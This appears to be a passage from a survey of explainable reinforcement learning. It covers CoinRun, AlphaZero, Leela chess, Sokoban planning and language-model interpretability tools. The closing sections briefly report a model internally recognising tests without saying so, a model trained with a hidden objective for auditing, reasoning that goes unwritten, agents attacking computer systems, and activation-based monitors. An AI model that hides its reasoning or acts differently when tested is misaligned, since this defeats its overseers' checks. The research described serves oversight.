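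Explanations of single actions can also miss distant goals. In Crafter, the diamond is worth 50 points and the discount factor is 0.95. A diamond 100 steps away is therefore currently worth only 50 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3 points, while a 1-point pickaxe five steps away is worth about 0.8. A list of the largest expected rewards would put the pickaxe first and might leave out the diamond, although the agent needs the pickaxe to get the diamond.

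### Causal graphs and separate rewards

The action influence models of Madumal and colleagues require a person to draw the causal graph. With nine variables, there are 9 × 8 = 72 possible arrows from one variable to another. Each arrow can belong to any of four actions, which makes 288 possibilities. The Humanoid robot has 348 inputs and therefore 120,756 possible arrows, before counting its actions. At one minute per arrow, checking them all would take about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work.

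This is an upper limit, because an expert could rule out many arrows at once. Doubling the number of variables roughly quadruples the number of possible arrows, so it grows much more slowly than the number of subsets for Shapley values. But people draw the graph by hand, so a faster computer doesn't help.

Researchers can combine variables to keep the graph small, as Yu and colleagues did when they reduced hundreds of StarCraft II variables to six. But any cause lost when the variables are combined will also be missing from the explanation. If "army size" replaces the position and health of each soldier, the graph can't show that an attack failed because the soldiers were scattered.

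Methods that separate the reward need less knowledge of the environment, but someone has to divide the reward into meaningful parts. Crafter's only penalties were for losing health, so Alabdulkarim and colleagues added others, such as a penalty for making weapons. This gave the explanations more to refer to but also changed what the agent learned. Comparing two routes also requires a simulator or an accurate model of the environment.

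In some practical tasks, the reward already consists of named parts that users understand. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, in *CrystalBox*, explain controllers for computer systems after training by splitting the expected return into parts. One application is video streaming, where a controller chooses the picture quality as the connection changes. Its reward might combine picture quality with a penalty for interruptions.

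### Methods that may scale better

Methods that use only an agent's Q-values or recordings avoid some of these difficulties. HIGHLIGHTS, for instance, finds important moments by subtracting the lowest Q-value from the highest. This calculation is the same however many inputs the agent has, and nobody has to name the inputs or draw a graph.

These methods still face the other two problems. HIGHLIGHTS depends on accurate Q-values, and it can't compare the Q-values of all actions if the actions are continuous. Five clips of 40 states each cover less than 1% of an Atari episode with 27,000 decisions. A larger task may have more kinds of important situations than five clips can show, and adding clips takes more of the viewer's time.

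Grouping actions can shorten an explanation without leaving out most of the episode. A 1,000-step landing might become "slow the fall, move above the pad and touch down". Wai and Geng apply this idea to teams of StarCraft agents by storing sequences of actions as episodes in a memory and combining similar episodes into strategies. Participants in a user study found the explanations these strategies gave comprehensible at different levels of detail.

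The study measured how explainable the strategies seemed to people but didn't test whether they were correct. A label such as "surround the enemy" could fit the recorded movements even if each agent was only keeping its distance from the others. Researchers could test the label by moving the enemy and checking whether the agents still try to surround it.

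## What has been explained in agents that do complex tasks?

The strongest studies of agents on difficult tasks test their explanations inside the agent's neural network. A network computes its output in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called its activity, to the next. Researchers look for parts of this activity that represent something people can name, such as an obstacle or a future move. They then change those parts and observe how the agent behaves. The StarCraft II explanations, by contrast, came from a causal graph of the game and did not examine the network.

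### Blinding an agent to one kind of obstacle

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent dodges enemies and spinning saws to collect a coin at the end of the level. The computer generates every level at random, so memorising a route doesn't help. In 2020, researchers trained a network on about 2 billion time steps of the game. The network received one 64 × 64 pixel image at a time, had no memory, and failed about 1 level in 200.

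The coin is the only reward, so the network's estimate of future return, V, is roughly its estimated chance of completing the level. To find out what raised or lowered V, the researchers used Integrated Gradients, but applied it to the activity a of a hidden layer instead of to the pixels:

attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

F is the part of the network that computes V from this layer, and ∇F measures how strongly V responds to each number in the layer. As α goes from 0 to 1, the layer's activity grows from zero to its actual level. The attributions add up to V minus the value the network would give if the layer's activity were zero.

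The researchers then grouped the numbers that tended to contribute together and looked at the game images in which each group was most active. Several groups had an obvious meaning, such as coins, saws or enemies moving left. These groups helped explain some failures. In one, an enemy briefly hid a saw, and the agent, which could not remember the saw, jumped too far and hit it. In another scene, V rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

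The researchers picked these examples by hand, and such interpretations can be as wrong as the saliency map explanations that Atrey and colleagues tested. To test the labels, they changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored either the group labelled "saws" or the group labelled "enemies moving left". If the labels were right, the edited agents should start to collide with those objects and no others. The table shows the share of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

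| Agent | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits had the predicted effects. Collisions with enemies moving right also rose in the last row, possibly because enemies can turn round.

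In a further test, the researchers made the saws invisible, and the original agent failed 32.2% of levels because of them. Editing the network had only about 40% of that effect, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws. The label "saws" is therefore a correct but incomplete explanation, and measuring what it leaves out required editing the network.

### Do varied levels make a network easier to read?

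The researchers found clear features in only one layer of the network, and only when they had trained it on many different levels. Their "diversity hypothesis" is that features people can interpret tend to arise if, and only if, the training environment is varied enough. An agent that always plays the same levels can succeed by memorising details that mean nothing to a person, but one that keeps meeting new levels needs features that work everywhere, such as one for saws in general.

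To test this, they varied the number of training levels across seven values and trained two agents at each value. Two researchers then independently judged which of each agent's eight features made sense. The table gives averages.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
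| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but the judgements were subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features and the other accepted 8.75%. The two researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. They still described the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

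CoinRun varies the layout of its levels but has only a handful of visual patterns. The researchers retrained the network with randomly generated pictures for the objects, hoping to make its response to visual details easier to interpret, but saw no noticeable difference. They suspect that the game can be solved with simple visual shortcuts whatever the objects look like. Variety may therefore make a network easier to interpret only if the task forces the agent to deal with that variety.

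If the hypothesis holds, small environments have a drawback for this kind of research. An agent trained on a single fixed maze has an easy task but may be harder to interpret than one trained on thousands of different mazes.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search that tries out possible sequences of moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that chess players did not already have.

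They represented each idea, or concept, as a direction v in the activity of one layer. A position contains more of the concept the further its activity lies in that direction. To find v, they solved

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the concept's constraints

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping this sum small sets most of the numbers to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The constraints require the direction to fit examples of the concept, including sequences of moves from AlphaZero's search. The researchers kept only directions that contained information absent from human games and that helped another AI system learn AlphaZero's moves.

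The researchers first tried the method on known themes from a standard set of chess puzzles. Shifting the network's activations slightly along the direction for a theme made AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses these directions to choose moves.

The researchers tested the new concepts by checking whether four grandmasters could learn them. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, among the best players in the world, and the fourth between 2600 and 2700. They first tried to solve puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

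| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's position, and then brought it back to that square. In one line of play, the weakness makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's moves, and in two of four new ones afterwards.

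The scores are encouraging, but they come from four grandmasters, and the last one solved just one more puzzle than before. The puzzles before and after were different, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty may have varied. The study also had no comparison group that spent the same time studying other strong moves. Some of the gain could therefore come from getting used to AlphaZero's style or the type of puzzle, rather than from learning a particular concept.

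The grandmasters learned from examples, as chess students usually do. The concepts had no names, so nobody explained them in words. However, the researchers measured how each new concept related to familiar ones, and the one in the bishop example was closely linked to "space", the amount of the board a player controls. Weaker players might learn nothing from such examples.

### Does a chess network look ahead?

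The grandmasters learned which moves AlphaZero prefers, but not how its network chooses them. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied how moves are chosen in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off its search and examined only the network that proposes moves, which has 109 million parameters and plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's search, so it is only indirectly a product of RL.

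The network could play this well by recognising patterns on the board or by working out what will happen next. In the researchers' main example, a puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity should contain information about h4 before any rook has moved there.

Leela's network has a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test this. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed, where a different move is best. They then copied the activity for a single square from the second run into the first, which is called activation patching. If the network's choice changed, it depended on something in that square's activity.

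In the middle layers, the square of the player's move after next, such as h4, mattered most. Replacing its activity in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. The researchers also tested the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the square they had altered. Replacing that square's activity had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

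Two further tests pointed the same way:

- **Cutting a connection.** One part of the network often carries information from the future move's square to the first move's square. The researchers set a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers. In more than 10% of puzzles, this had at least the effect of a drop from 50% to 18%.
- **Reading out the future move.** A probe trained on the network's activity predicted the player's next move but one with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights.

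These results come from a narrow selection of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025) later found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, but that its look-ahead varies greatly from position to position.

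### Finding the right move and playing another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of puzzles in which the same network works out the solution and then plays a different move. An explanation of how the network looks ahead should therefore help to predict its moves, but may not be enough on its own.

To find the move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer, they passed that layer's activity to the output and removed what the later layers would have added. In many puzzles, the network ranked the right move first at a middle or late layer but not in its final output. They selected puzzles in much the same way as Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In nearly half of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ended in checkmate.

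The researchers repeated the patching, cutting and probing tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. So the network was still looking ahead, but its move preferences changed in the last layers. The correct solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of forgotten puzzles, but the network replaced it with a quiet move in 68%. The later layers increasingly favoured safe play, as measured by standard chess criteria such as king safety.

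To test whether this preference caused the errors, the researchers shifted activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but the shift affected more than those errors. With it, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, and failed 129 that it had previously got right. Puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive moves, so a more aggressive network should do better on them for more than one reason. Sandmann and colleagues say they can't yet describe how the network implements its preference for safety.

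In the forgotten puzzles, the explanation "Leela looks ahead and finds the checkmate" is true of the network's middle layers, but a user who relied on it would predict the wrong move. Even a well-tested account of one mechanism can have low fidelity to what the agent does, because other mechanisms may outweigh it.

### Plans on a small grid

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The grid is as small as those in many grid worlds, and the player can see all of it. But a box pushed into a corner can never be moved out, so one wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the player notices. Sokoban is therefore a common test of planning, and no known method efficiently solves every Sokoban puzzle.

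AlphaZero's search plans by applying the rules of chess to imagined moves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent that had no built-in planner or model of the rules. The agent was a recurrent network that processed each board in three rounds before every move, and it trained on 250 million steps of play. Earlier work had shown that such agents play better with extra rounds of computation, as expected of a planner, but complicated rules of thumb might produce the same effect.

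Bush and colleagues set out three conditions for saying that an agent plans. It has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of two pieces of information about every square:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto it, if at all?
- In which direction will it next push a box off it, if at all?

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right or never. The network keeps 32 numbers for each square in each layer, and the researchers trained probes to read the answers from these numbers. A probe for one square had only 160 parameters (32 numbers × 5 answers), too few for the probe to work out a plan by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the board instead of the network's activity.

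The answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The researchers could watch several paths grow at a time, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In one example, the agent's arrows first followed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one. The plans also had flaws, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a path.

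A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so the researchers altered the activity that represented the arrows. By doing this, they could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different plan. This meets the third condition and is much stronger evidence of planning in the Sokoban agent than plausible arrows alone. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues as further evidence of planning in Sokoban agents.

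The method relied on this network storing information about each square of the board in a matching place, so the researchers knew where to look. They could also guess what a plan would consist of. Leela's network has the same advantage, with one list of numbers per chess square. A network that controls a walking robot from a few dozen joint angles and speeds has no such layout, and it is less obvious what its plans would look like. This kind of explanation may therefore work for difficult tasks, but it may be harder when a network's internal layout is unfamiliar.

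### Driving, robots and industry

The chess and Sokoban studies tested explanations against the network, mostly for the benefit of researchers. In practical applications, people also have to act on the explanations, and there is less evidence of them doing so.

HighJax measures risky driving but doesn't yet explain it. The decision tree for the simulated power grid and TalkToAgent's answers about its water tanks are explanations that an operator could use. But the tree's higher reward and TalkToAgent's success in picking the right tool don't show that these explanations would help an operator make better decisions.

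*Robots That Know What to Ask* comes closer, because the person correcting the robot arm has to use the explanation to choose the next demonstration.

NetEase's repair of the fighters in Naraka: Bladepoint is the clearest case of an explanation changing a decision. The agent was complex, but the explanation pointed to a single input that the engineers already understood, and they could confirm the diagnosis by retraining the fighters.

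### Language models as agents

Developers also use RL to train large language models, which increasingly work as agents that write code or operate software. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. A task can take many thousands of actions.

Few XRL methods fit an agent of this kind. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 10³⁰¹ subsets, too many to compute exact Shapley values, and a decision tree over individual tokens would be unreadable. Reward decomposition needs a separate Q-value for each type of reward, which these models normally don't provide. *Why2Speak* instead used probes and a language model's written reasons, with inconclusive results.

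Researchers mostly use tools developed for language models in general. Like the chess and Sokoban methods, these tools read a network's internal activity and sometimes alter it. The problems can be similar too. Sandmann and colleagues point to studies in which language models had the correct answer in their middle layers but gave a wrong one, for example to agree with the user.

One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activity as a small number of active features from a large set. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words.

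A variant first averages the activity over a whole turn of the conversation. If 50 features were active at each of 1,000 tokens, this would reduce 50,000 activations to 50. In one test, a model wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The ordinary features mostly concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. But the judge picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using the averaged features, compared with 95% using the ordinary ones. The averaged description is shorter but loses detail, as summaries of Atari agents do.

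Natural language autoencoders go further and translate activity directly into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together:

1. The first receives a list of numbers from inside the model and writes a description of it.
2. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
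3. RL rewards both for accurate reconstruction.

If the second copy can rebuild the activity from the text, the text must carry information about it. This test is unusually direct, but a description could contain a false detail and still lead to a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful or readable explanations, although the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

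Auditors used the method to examine Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, although the model had not written this anywhere. They checked these findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt. Most of the saliency map claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey lacked this kind of follow-up experiment.

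Checking an explanation is easier when the right answer is known in advance. Greydanus and colleagues used this approach on Atari agents with planted hints. Anthropic extended it to language models by training one to pursue a hidden objective and having four teams investigate the model without knowing what the objective was. In a later automated test of this kind, AI agents with natural language autoencoders did better than those with other tools, and could succeed even without the model's training data. As with ReCCoVER, finding a planted fault doesn't show how many unknown ones a tool would miss.

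Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads concepts from a model's middle layers by averaging estimates of how changes there would affect its later output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that estimates from some parts of the text were noisy enough to distort the average. A version that mostly discards these noisy estimates was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

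These tools reflect a change of aim. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving practical problems. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, where the team used to aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms and now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months.

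One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how it reaches its answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Another reason is that AI agents have done harm, including attacks on other people's computer systems, and investigators want to know what led to these actions. Anthropic now runs monitors on models in use that are based on tools for translating internal activity into text. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.
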